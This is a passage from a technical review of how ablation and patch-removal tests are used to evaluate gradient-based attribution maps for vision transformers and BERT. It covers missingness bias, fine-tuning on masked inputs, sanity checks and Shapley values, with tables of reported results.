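Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, developed a correction for gradient-based attribution in vision transformers and tested it by deleting patches in order of relevance. Where the model allowed it, they used **true token masking**, which removes tokens completely but keeps the original positions of the rest. If the model instead renumbered the 195 patches left after one deletion, every patch after the gap would move back one place, and the first patch in each later row would move to the right-hand end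 of the row above. The score would then include the effect of scrambling the image. Jain and colleagues avoid this in the same way, by adding the position vectors before deleting tokens.

Mehri and colleagues give three reasons for not painting patches black. Painting a patch black doesn't remove content that is already dark, such as a black drawing on a white background. The black square can also create artefacts unlike anything in the training data. Finally, the model may use a patch's token as a scratchpad for its own computations, and it can still do so when the patch is black.

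The scratchpad argument works when we want to know what the patch's own content contributes. Losing the scratchpad is then an unwanted side effect, as with the high-norm tokens in SigLIP 2, though mainly when the token is removed inside the network. The argument doesn't work when we want to know what the token does in the network, because the scratchpad is part of that and should be removed too.

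Keeping the positions also has a drawback, because they reveal the outline of the gap. One missing patch reveals little, but removing the hundred patches that a good attribution map ranks highest may leave a hole in the shape of a fish, which a model could learn to recognise. Covert and colleagues suspected that the outline leaked information in this way when they retrained classifiers on images with the top-ranked patches removed.

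### Black squares against dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels one after another, painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S. They removed the patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For both models, they ranked the patches by salience using a gradient-based map from a ResNet-50.

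When half of each image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid with scattered black squares looks like a crossword, so these predictions are reasonable labels for the mask. ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. For the same photograph, ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug".

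The same contrast appeared across the whole sample. Once a quarter of the image (49 of 196 patches) was gone, ResNet-50's new predictions had little relation to its original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S kept most of its predictions much longer, and those that changed tended to move to a related class. Its predictions also stayed spread over the thousand classes about as evenly as before.

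This affects heat maps. LIME is an attribution method that fits a linear model to the outputs for many random removals, here 1,000 per image. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. The researchers also removed the patches that four maps ranked highest: the network's own map, one from a second ResNet-50 trained with another random seed, one from ViT-S, and a random one. All four removals changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so ablation didn't distinguish a real explanation from noise. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, removing the patches ranked highest by its own map changed predictions most, and removing those from the random map changed them little. The maps for ViT-S were also perfectly consistent, but only because a dropped token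 has no colour to vary.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from dropping tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested ViT-S with black patches. It was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. This fits the occlusion test by Naseer and colleagues, in which transformers did far better than ResNet-50 although every model got black patches. A likely reason is that a black square of 16 × 16 pixels fills exactly one token, so no other token contains its edge, while a convolutional filter slides across the edges and responds to them.

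These results give good grounds for preferring dropped tokens, but they come from a coarse test, which removed dozens of patches and measured changes in the top class. A leave-one-out score is often a change of about 0.01 in a probability, and a removal effect of that size would almost never change the top class. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the second bracket is small compared with the first for a single patch.

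### How far the predictions drift

Covert and colleagues used a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the list of class probabilities for the full image and q the list for the masked one, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

summed over the classes. It is zero when the two lists match. If the full image gives goldfish 0.9 and everything else 0.1, and the masked image gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

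A removal method that keeps the divergence low is preferable, even though predictions should change when information disappears. The average divergence depends on q only through −Σ p ln q, which is linear in p. Averaged over all images that share the same visible patches, the divergence is therefore a fixed amount plus the distance from f\*, the average full-image prediction for those images, to q. The fixed amount comes from the lost information and is the same for every method that hides the patches completely, so any difference between two such methods comes from the removal effect alone. Including blurring would make the comparison unfair, because blurring could get a low divergence by failing to hide the patches, and Covert and colleagues left it out.

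They tested ViT-Base classifiers on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), on MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal) and on photographs of pets. Without changing the classifiers, they tried five ways of removing random patches:

- masking attention before the softmax
- masking it after the softmax
- setting the pixels to zero
- setting the token embeddings to zero
- putting in random patches from other images.

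They then fine-tuned the classifiers on images with missing patches and repeated two of the tests, attention masking and zero pixels.

With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods raised the divergence only slightly, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. Beyond that, the divergence grew for all the methods without fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned versions performed about equally well and did best at every number of missing patches.

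Solha Kang and colleagues argued that a shortened sequence stays within the model's natural input space. The drift is evidence against this as a general claim. A transformer can process 100 tokens, but a classifier trained only on complete images has never had to make a prediction from so few. Kang's leave-one-out experiment removes only 0.5% of the patches, which is far inside the range where the methods behaved well, so the argument is much safer there than for a deletion curve that ends with every patch removed.

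The tie between the two fine-tuned versions is perhaps the more surprising result. Dropping tokens had no clear advantage over zeroing patches once fine-tuning had trained the model to treat a patch of zeros as a mask token.

### Medical images, where black has a meaning

Oesophageal manometry records pressure in the gullet. Doctors recognise some diseases by the absence of normal pressure waves, which appears in the recording as low values. Filling a region with zeros may therefore add signs of disease where there were none, and it does not remove signs that already appear as low values.

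Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, measured how much such choices matter for integrated gradients, which needs a baseline image to represent absence. They compared the usual baselines with a generated image of how the same patient's scan might look if healthy. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the region that the expert annotations mark as diseased, so lower is better:

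| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Healthy version (from a diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A black baseline does better than a white one on manometry and brain scans but slightly worse on chest X-rays. Blurring is the worst of the three standard choices on manometry and the best on chest X-rays. Each column uses the same classifier and attribution method throughout. A gradient-based method that relies on a baseline therefore has the same problem as ablation, and switching to one still requires choosing a replacement value.

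Geiger and colleagues also ran ablation tests, replacing the top-ranked pixels with the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average healthy scan. The results varied with the fill, and they found no criterion for deciding which fill to trust. They then built a reference map by taking the scores from the black baseline and deleting everything outside the marked region, so its false share is 0. If the ablation tests measured medical meaning, this map should rank near the top, but it wasn't consistently among the best. They concluded that ablation tests don't meaningfully measure attribution quality in their setting.

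The reference map correctly shows where the disease is, but the classifier may have used something else. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that ablation may still capture which pixels matter to the classifier, and that their experiment can't separate this from the disturbance caused by the fill. Their conclusion is therefore only that ablation doesn't measure agreement with doctors, which its defenders never claimed. The dependence on the fill is more damaging because it also applies to faithfulness.

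Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, found a case where the design of an ablation reversed the conclusion. Their models watch an ultrasound clip of the heart and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To test whether a model uses the ventricle, they replaced it with pixels drawn at random from the surrounding tissue, because they argue that a black hole in the image would itself be a signal. They also did this to a region of equal area elsewhere and compared the effects.

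Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each 32-frame clip, which makes those frames the obvious ones to ablate. For VideoMAE, a video transformer, the results were:

| Frames ablated | Effect of the ventricle relative to the control region | Cases where nothing moved the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| the 2 traced frames | 0.95 | 95% |
| all 32 frames | 2.0 | 62% |

Removing the ventricle from the whole clip affected the model's estimate twice as much as removing the control region. When only two frames were ablated, neither the ventricle nor the region that the model's attribution map had picked out appeared to matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, removing the ventricle from those frames changed the estimate by 0.0173, and removing the control region changed it by 0.0182. The two-frame result alone would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the ventricle.

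The fill was the same in both experiments, so missingness bias doesn't explain the reversal. Han and Kim attribute it to the 30 intact frames, which still show the ventricle. This is redundancy again, across frames rather than patches, and even a perfectly clean removal would not have prevented the reversal.

Their control region is still worth copying. Without it, the change of 0.0173 might have been mistaken for evidence that the model uses the ventricle, when filling in other tissue had just as large an effect. The control estimates the second bracket directly but only roughly, because it destroys some information of its own and the fill may disturb the model more in some places than in others. The fill also preserves the region's brightness and position, so, as Han and Kim point out, a model that relied only on where the dark area lies would count as not using the ventricle.

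### Training with missing tokens

One reply is that this is a training problem. A model that has seen many images with missing patches will no longer mistake masked patches for a crossword, and Jain and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-50. After they retrained it with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions changed much less when patches were removed, and ablation could again be used to distinguish the model's LIME map from a random one.

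The evidence conflicts on whether transformers need training with missing tokens. Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S behaved largely the same with and without such training, and they concluded that it is unnecessary when tokens are dropped. Covert and colleagues found that it made attention masking considerably better, on both classification accuracy and KL divergence. Differences in their models and datasets may explain the disagreement. It is probably safer to assume that the training helps when many tokens are missing and matters less when only one is.

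Retraining produces a different model. Jain and colleagues object to retraining benchmarks for this reason, since a result for the retrained network may not hold for the original. Fine-tuning changes the model less, and Covert and colleagues train the new model to reproduce the old one's predictions. But two models can agree on complete images and rely on different patches. The training objective even encourages this, because the new model must reach the same prediction from whichever patches are visible. That favours using evidence spread over many patches, which makes leave-one-out scores smaller.

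Fine-tuning also changes what "absent" means. Covert and colleagues prove that the ideal fine-tuned model outputs f\*, the average prediction given the visible patches. For example, a classifier might output 1 only if it finds both the head and the tail of a fish. If a hidden tail is treated as missing, the output drops to 0 and the tail scores 1. But if 90% of the photographs that show a head also show a tail, the ideal fine-tuned model outputs 0.9 when the tail is hidden, because the tail is probably there. The tail then scores only 0.1. If 90% of the photographs that show a tail also show a head, the head scores 0.1 too, so the two patches look almost redundant even though the classifier needs both.

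The scores now depend on how often heads and tails occur together, so the same classifier would get different scores with a different collection of photographs. This violates the requirement that a ground truth depend only on the function the model computes, although the scores may still be the right answer to a question about information.

A simple way to avoid changing the model is to train the classifier with random masking from the start and deploy that version. The same model is then both explained and deployed, and it has been trained on images with missing patches. Covert and colleagues also tested such a classifier. But the patches still interact, so both fish in the photograph with two goldfish would still score zero.

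## Ablation as a sanity check for gradient-based attribution

A gradient map isn't necessarily wrong where it differs from leave-one-out scores, because patches interact and removing them can disturb the model. Ablation may still be reliable enough to catch a map that is unrelated to the model's behaviour. If removing the 20 patches that a map ranks highest changes the output no more than removing 20 random patches, the ranking has failed a test that any useful ranking should pass. Researchers who take the middle view of ablation look for such failures but don't treat a pass as proof that the map is right.

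Passing the ablation check proves little about an attribution map, because many different maps can pass. Suppose an object covers 60 patches, and removing any 20 of them halves the class probability, while removing 20 background patches leaves it unchanged. Any map that ranks the 60 object patches above the background will pass, even if it ranks them in the wrong order. Passing shows that the map found the object, but not that its scores for individual patches are right.

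### How to run the check

The check compares the effects of removing equal numbers of patches from different parts of a map's ranking. For a map of ViT-B/16 with one score per patch token, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the complete image and record the logit of the class.
2. Remove the 20 top-ranked patches and record the drop.
3. Go back to the complete image, remove 20 random patches and record the drop. Do this ten times with a new selection each time.
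4. Go back to the complete image and remove the 20 bottom-ranked patches.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with another removal method, for example blurring the patches after first dropping their tokens.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with square blocks of patches, ranking each block by the sum of its scores, and compare the top-ranked blocks with random blocks of the same size.
7. Do the same for a few hundred images.

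Testing twelve groups of patches with two removal methods and two shapes takes 48 extra model runs per image, about a quarter of what a full leave-one-out map needs. A map passes if, with both removal methods, removing its top-ranked patches usually causes a clearly larger drop than removing random ones, and removing its bottom-ranked patches a smaller drop. Using a second method guards against results caused by the removal method itself, such as by black squares. One of the shapes is a block because neighbouring patches can often replace one another, as Wyatt and colleagues found in DINOv3.

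With gradient times input, "bottom-ranked" patches can be those with negative scores, which count against the class, or those with scores near zero. Removing patches with negative scores should raise the output, while removing those with scores near zero should leave it nearly unchanged. Both predictions are worth testing.

Most published checks remove patches cumulatively, without restoring the complete image between removals. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, sets the 196 patches of a vision transformer to zero one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and scores a map by the area between the two curves. A random ranking would score about zero. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, AGCAM 0.369, LRP 0.340 and attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps across layers, 0.269. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from the reverse order. When the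 most important patches were removed first, AGCAM did slightly better (0.161 against 0.165; lower is better).

Cumulative removal can't show whether the lowest-ranked pixels matter, because they are removed last, when the model no longer recognises anything. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a linnet, comparing an established attribution method, raw attention and random scores. For all three, the model had lost more than 0.9 of its confidence once 30% of the pixels were gone, and removing the rest changed almost nothing, so all three scored well.

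Their remedy is to split the pixels into ten equal groups by rank and remove each group from the complete image. For every pair of groups, they check whether the group with the higher total score sᵢ also causes at least as large a drop as the group with the lower total sⱼ:

SaCo = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

The sign is positive if the drops are in the expected order and negative otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1, and random scores give about 0. Because of the weighting, the penalty is larger when a map puts two groups with very different scores in the wrong order.

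### Changing the model instead of the image

Many researchers know the term "sanity check" from work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. According to *Back to the Baseline*, they gradually replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, and also trained models on random labels, to see how the attribution maps changed. If a method's maps barely change, they depend only on the image, like the output of an edge detector, and can't explain what the model has learned.

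The randomisation test changes the model's weights, while ablation changes the image, so a map can pass either test and fail the other. A map that always gives the centre of the image the highest scores would pass many ablation checks, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. It would fail the randomisation test because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A map that gives the highest scores to the patches the model uses least would fail ablation, but it would pass the randomisation test because randomising the weights would change it completely.

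It therefore makes sense to run both, as *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does for a vision transformer whose class score is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the object, such as a bird's wing. On photographs of birds and aircraft, randomising the model components learned for the task reduced the correlation between the old and new explanations to zero and accuracy to near chance.

### Agreement that follows from the algebra

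Gradient attribution and leave-one-out ablation aren't independent methods, so a close match between their maps doesn't independently confirm either one. The following derivation shows this dependence using only the definitions of the scores.

Suppose the output is affine in each token separately. With all the other tokens held fixed, it then has the form

f(x) = A + B · xᵢ

where A and B can depend on the other tokens in any way. Replacing xᵢ with zero leaves A, so the leave-one-out score is B · xᵢ. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is B, so gradient times input is also B · xᵢ. The two scores are equal no matter how strongly the tokens interact, because A and B absorb the interactions.

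The OR function has this form. Its output is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are 1 if the corresponding token is present and 0 if it is absent. The derivative with respect to p₁ is 1 − p₂, which is 0 when the second token is present. When both tokens are present, gradient times input therefore gives each a score of 0, as ablation does. For the photograph with two goldfish, the gradient and ablation maps would agree perfectly, but both would give the fish zero relevance.

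Softmax pooling gives nearly the same result. As we saw, the derivative with respect to a token's presence is aᵢ(vᵢ − F), and the score for dropping the token is this derivative multiplied by 1/(1 − aᵢ). This factor is positive, so the two scores always have the same sign, and if attention is equal across the patches, their correlation is 1. The gradient scores would therefore pass an ablation check, even in the earlier example with patches worth 4, 4, 4 and 0, where both methods give the empty patch the largest score in absolute value.

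Some gradient-based methods avoid this by leaving out part of the derivative. The expression aᵢ(vᵢ − F) is the sum of aᵢvᵢ, the effect with the attention weights held constant, and −aᵢF, the effect of the change in those weights. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) makes a similar split in every layer of a vision transformer and discards the part that comes from changes in the layer's own weighting, because that part can change a lot when the image changes slightly. In the four-patch example, keeping only aᵢvᵢ gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. Such a map will disagree with token dropping about the empty patch, but it would be odd to call that an error, since the method leaves the term out on purpose.

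Integrated gradients can also match ablation by construction, if a researcher moves only one component from its replacement value to its actual value. The score then equals the change in output between those two points by completeness, and that change is the ablation effect. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for parts of a small transformer, such as attention heads, and got correlations above 0.9995 with the measured effects. McCann calls the result tautological and uses it only to check the code.

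The single gradient at the actual activations did much worse, with correlations to the measured effects of −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann attributes this to training ending near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and noisy and predicts little about a large change. So the equalities above show that agreement can be automatic, but they don't show that trained transformers usually produce it. Standard integrated gradients moves all the inputs at once, so it doesn't guarantee agreement either.

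### Low correlations and good rankings

The BERT experiments by You and colleagues show that a method's agreement with leave-one-out may be a poor predictor of its success at joint removal. They used full film reviews from IMDB and short passages from film reviews in SST. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between its two removal curves, where wider is again better.

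| Ranking by | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, AttnLRP had a correlation of only 0.22 with leave-one-out, yet its ranking did slightly better than the leave-one-out ranking at joint removal. On IMDB, both versions of LRP agreed only weakly with leave-one-out but had more than twice the gap of leave-one-out. Integrated gradients did badly on every measure. Its negative gap on IMDB means that removing the tokens it ranked most relevant first did less damage than starting with those it ranked least relevant.

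On the short texts in SST, leave-one-out was good at finding words that BERT could do without, but not at finding the words whose combined removal did the most damage. When the least relevant tokens were removed first, its ranking preserved the output best (1.11, against 0.88 for AttnLRP). When the most relevant were removed first, it did hardly better than integrated gradients (0.33 against 0.36, where lower is better), while AttnLRP reached 0.05.

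On IMDB, single-token ablation was also poor at identifying dispensable words. It scored 2.20 when the least relevant tokens were removed first, compared with 3.72 for AttnLRP and 2.85 for attention rollout. Redundancy would explain this, because long reviews often state their opinion several times. The set-up may also account for part of the gap. To save time, You et al. removed IMDB tokens in chunks of 16 for the curves but one at a time for the correlations, and single-token scores may not reliably predict the effect of removing a whole chunk.

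You et al. also tried AttnLRP with the attention weights held constant in some layers, as in CP-LRP. On SST, holding them constant in the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55 but lowered the gap from 0.83 to 0.77. On IMDB, doing so in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 and raised the gap from 6.36 to 6.67. They write that the gains were largest in the middle and later layers on both measures. The SST correlations fit that description well, but their other figures are too mixed to support much of a pattern.

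The near-zero average correlations for integrated gradients may be less informative than they look. You et al. scaled each text's scores to sum to one before correlating them. If the raw scores add up to a negative number, this scaling reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation. An average near zero could then hide strong correlations in both directions, unless they took absolute values first.

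### The same comparison on image patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) ran the closest equivalent for images in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 squares, set one square at a time to zero, and recorded the drop in the logit. They then added up the attribution scores inside each square and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. To limit missingness bias, they had first fine-tuned each model on images, half of which had one random square missing. After fine-tuning, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.7% on complete images and from 57.9% to 64.6% on images with the most damaging square removed.

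On a ResNet-50, the best of the methods that work with any network was integrated gradients with random noise as the baseline, which reached a correlation of only 0.25. Scores on ViT-B/16 were lower still, and the best methods were the same version of integrated gradients and a version of LRP for transformers. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are 56 pixels wide, or three and a half patch tokens, so their edges cut through the middle of some tokens. This may have lowered the transformer's scores a little, although the fine-tuning should have reduced the problem.

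The correlations also depend on the size of the squares. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 squares instead of 16, most methods had correlations between 0 and 0.06. A map with one score per patch token has 196 squares, so a near-zero correlation with leave-one-out is probably normal at that resolution, even for methods that do fairly well on larger regions. Such a correlation alone is not enough reason to reject a gradient map.

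Models that add up separate pieces of evidence get much higher correlations. BagNet-33, a convolutional network that scores small regions independently and averages the results, reached 0.797. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, the correlation between each part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94 on 200 test images, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing models. Attribution and ablation divide interactions differently, so we would expect them to agree when there is little interaction, as in the linear case. Hesse and colleagues found lower correlations in deeper and wider networks, which they describe as harder to attribute correctly. The slope at the original image may simply predict less about the effect of a large change when the function is more complicated.

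Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers, using their coefficient for separately removed groups. On ImageNet, Transformer-MM, which combines attention with gradients across all layers, scored highest at 0.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. CP-LRP scored only 0.02, although it agreed with leave-one-out better than any other method in BERT. The BERT and vision results use different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that methods rank the same on images as on text.

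Gradients improved the maps in this test. Raw attention from the last layer scored 0.18, and weighting it by its gradient raised the score to 0.38. Attention combined across all layers scored 0.25 without gradients and 0.46 with them.

On the usual cumulative measures, random scores did about as well as several established methods, and better than some. Integrated gradients did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst when the least relevant were removed first. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures are inconsistent. A plausible explanation is that integrated gradients and random scores both rank pixels in a scattered, grainy order. Removing pixels from either end of such a ranking leaves holes all over the image and damages nearly every patch token, so the output drops quickly either way. If so, the results reflected the shape of the holes, and comparing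 whole patches with random patches, or blocks with random blocks, would have shown this.

Attribution scores can agree much better with ablation effects where "absent" has an obvious meaning. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (October 2026) trained a small module that edits a language model's internal state at every token, so that the model behaves as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed it. They scored the edits with integrated gradients, then set selected edits to zero. The median rank correlation between the scores and the effects of zeroing was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in the other.

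Removal is unusually clean here because it returns the token to its normal, unedited state. Integrated gradients also started from zero edits, so both methods used the same reference. But the correlation for each text covers only ten edits, and Im and colleagues chose five of them for their large scores. A high correlation is easier to get from such a sample than across all tokens.

They also included a control that image studies could copy. The size of an edit alone correlated with its effect at 0.36 and 0.53. The equivalent for images would be the size of the difference between a patch and its replacement. If that difference predicts the ablation scores as well as the gradient map does, agreement between the map and the scores may only show that large changes to the image have large effects.

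### Picking the winner by picking the removal method

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection to any test of this kind in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*: a deletion test is itself an attribution method. The test removes some fraction of the features and records the change in the output. Removing a single token gives the leave-one-out score. So a researcher who grades a map this way measures how similar two attribution methods are, and needs a separate argument that the grading method is faithful.

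Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a BERT classifier for film-review sentences, using three methods that all work by altering the text:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word.
- Marg averages over the words that BERT considers likely in that position.
- HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with an empty padding token.

They then graded the three methods with the same formula and changed only how the test modified the words (higher is better):

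| Method | Deleting important words | Replacing important words with likely ones | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. The padding test is an imperfect example because it changes both which words the researcher modifies and how. But leave-one-out and Marg swap ranks on two measures when the only change is that the test replaces words instead of deleting them. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare attribution methods.

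None of the three methods uses gradients, so the experiment doesn't show directly that gradient maps have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* shows it for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, removing feature i changes the output by its coefficient times its value, so gradient times input gives the best order. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the average change depends only on the coefficient, so the plain gradient gives the best order. The earlier example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃, has no interactions between features, but its most important feature at (4, 1, 2) still depends on the removal method. It is x₁ when the test replaces features with zero and x₂ when it adds noise.

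Hesse and colleagues partly address this problem by fine-tuning on incomplete images. After that, the ranking of methods hardly depended on the replacement. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the one for blur. Integrated gradients with a noise baseline even beat the version with a zero baseline when the test itself used zeros, the reverse of the pattern in Ju's experiment. So the fine-tuning seems to remove much of the room for manipulation, at least when only one square is missing. But it also changed which methods did best, from Grad-CAM and its relatives to integrated gradients.

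The circularity argument matters most for rankings of attribution methods, where a difference of 0.01 may decide which is best. A sanity check needs less precision, because it compares one map with random selections of patches and looks for a large difference. Nothing in Ju's table suggests that a random ranking would score best under any removal method, but this could happen if removing patches badly disturbs the model. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for a ResNet-50, the random map did about as well as the attribution maps.

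### What a failed check can mean

An attribution fails the check when removing its top-ranked patches affects the model no more than removing random ones. The attribution may be wrong, the patches may interact, or the removal may have disturbed the model so much that the differences disappeared.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a failure of this sort with a convolutional network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Averaged over 200 images, the area under the deletion curve was 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM and 0.225 for random removal, so removing pixels at random destroyed the prediction faster than removing the highlighted ones. The paper attributes this to redundancy. The leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can lose the highlighted region and still recognise the disease from the rest. Both maps beat random on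 the insertion test, as expected if this explanation is right.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has the same weakness as the tests on grainy maps. Grad-CAM highlights compact regions, whereas the random control may have removed scattered pixels. That would damage the texture of the entire leaf, which would especially impair a leaf disease classifier. Removing a compact region at a random position would have been a better control. The insertion result is also inconclusive, because *Back to the Baseline* found that about 80% of the insertion score builds up while the images are still very unlike normal ones.

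A researcher can usually narrow down the cause with a few more runs. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Further test | Wrong attribution | Redundancy | Removal artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove whole blocks around the top-ranked patches, and random blocks of the same size | still no larger drop than random | clearly larger drop than random | depends on the removal method |
| Keep only the top-ranked patches and remove the rest | no better than keeping random ones | much better than keeping random ones | unreliable, since most of the image is gone |
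| Switch to another removal method | fails again | fails again | result changes |
| Remove patches that can't affect the answer | output stays the same | output stays the same | output changes |

The researcher should first look at the sizes of the drops. If every group of 20 patches takes the probability to nearly zero, including the random groups, the check can't distinguish between them, as with the linnet once 30% of its pixels were gone. The researcher should then remove fewer patches. If no group has any effect, the probability may be too close to its maximum to show a difference, and the logit may still show one. Patches that the model relies on jointly can also blur the comparison, because removing a random group that contains just one of them destroys the combination. Using smaller groups helps with this too.

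The last test in the table requires patches that are known to be irrelevant, which are hard to find in an ordinary photograph. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem by asking a vision-language model questions that don't depend on the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Setting the top-ranked patches to zero then barely changed the probability of the answer. The paper presents this as support for its attribution method, but zeroing any other patches would probably have given the same result, because the model didn't need the image. The test is more useful as evidence about the removal method, since it suggests that zeroing patches doesn't disrupt the model in general, although it might still do so when the question is about the image.

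Interactions and artefacts can occur together, so the results won't always fit one column. If a map fails with both single patches and blocks, under two removal methods, and its top-ranked patches do no better than random ones when all other patches are removed, the attribution is the most likely cause. Even then, the failure doesn't count against a map that was only meant to show local sensitivity.

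## Whether another reference can replace ablation

Another reference might do better than single-token ablation, which can miscount interactions and disturb the model. Researchers have tried averaging over many ablations, building models whose correct attributions they know in advance, retraining the model after removal, and moving a patch's internal activations into a blank image. Each method fixes at least one of ablation's faults but not all of them, and most still depend on removing or inserting something.

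### Shapley values and interaction indices

In the photograph with two goldfish, Shapley values give each fish half the credit instead of none. Computing these values directly takes too many model runs, so Covert and colleagues trained a second vision transformer, ViT Shapley, to estimate them for all 196 patches of an image in one pass.

They had no correct Shapley values to train on, but they didn't need any, because Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem. The training procedure shows the classifier a random set S of patches and penalises the explainer by

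(f(S) − f(∅) − Σ φᵢ)², summed over the patches i in S

where φᵢ is the explainer's score for patch i. It also forces all the scores to add up to f(N) − f(∅). This is a linear fit, like the ones behind leave-one-out and ContextCite, but with different weights on the sets. A set of k patches comes up with probability proportional to 1/(k(196 − k)), so training uses sets of one patch about 49 times as often as sets of 98.

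Covert and colleagues prove that the error in the explainer's scores goes to zero as its training loss approaches its minimum. Nobody knows that minimum for a real classifier, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how large a given explainer's error is. In their tests, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, after KernelSHAP had used roughly 120,000 model runs per image, compared with the 196 runs needed for a leave-one-out map.

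They then compared the two kinds of map on 1,000 ImageNette images and on abnormal X-rays from MURA:

| Ranking by | ImageNette: insertion (higher is better) | ImageNette: deletion (lower is better) | MURA: insertion | MURA: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

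On ImageNette, deleting patches in leave-one-out order did only slightly more damage than deleting them at random, which is expected if most patches are redundant. Shapley values were far better at finding patches whose joint removal matters. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because they average over every number of missing patches and a deletion curve covers the same range. When Covert and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted effects at a fixed number of patches, leave-one-out did best for large sets and ViT Shapley for smaller ones.

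They also correlated the summed scores of patch groups of all sizes with the model's predictions. ViT Shapley reached 0.711 on ImageNette and leave-one-out only 0.140, but this measure is easy to misread. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.703 although it failed to beat a random order on insertion and deletion. Any map of positive scores probably does well here, because larger groups have larger sums and the class probability also rises as more of the image appears. The results for the wrong classes support this explanation. Their probability should fall instead, and SmoothGrad's correlation dropped to −0.683 while ViT Shapley's stayed at 0.672.

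Shapley values make the problem of removing patches worse. Leave-one-out removes 0.5% of the patches, but the Shapley average gives equal weight to every number of missing patches, so about three quarters of its comparisons use images with more than a quarter of the patches missing. The predictions of unmodified classifiers drift when that many patches are missing. Covert and colleagues therefore used their fine-tuned classifier both to compute the scores and to test them, so the scores describe that classifier, not the original.

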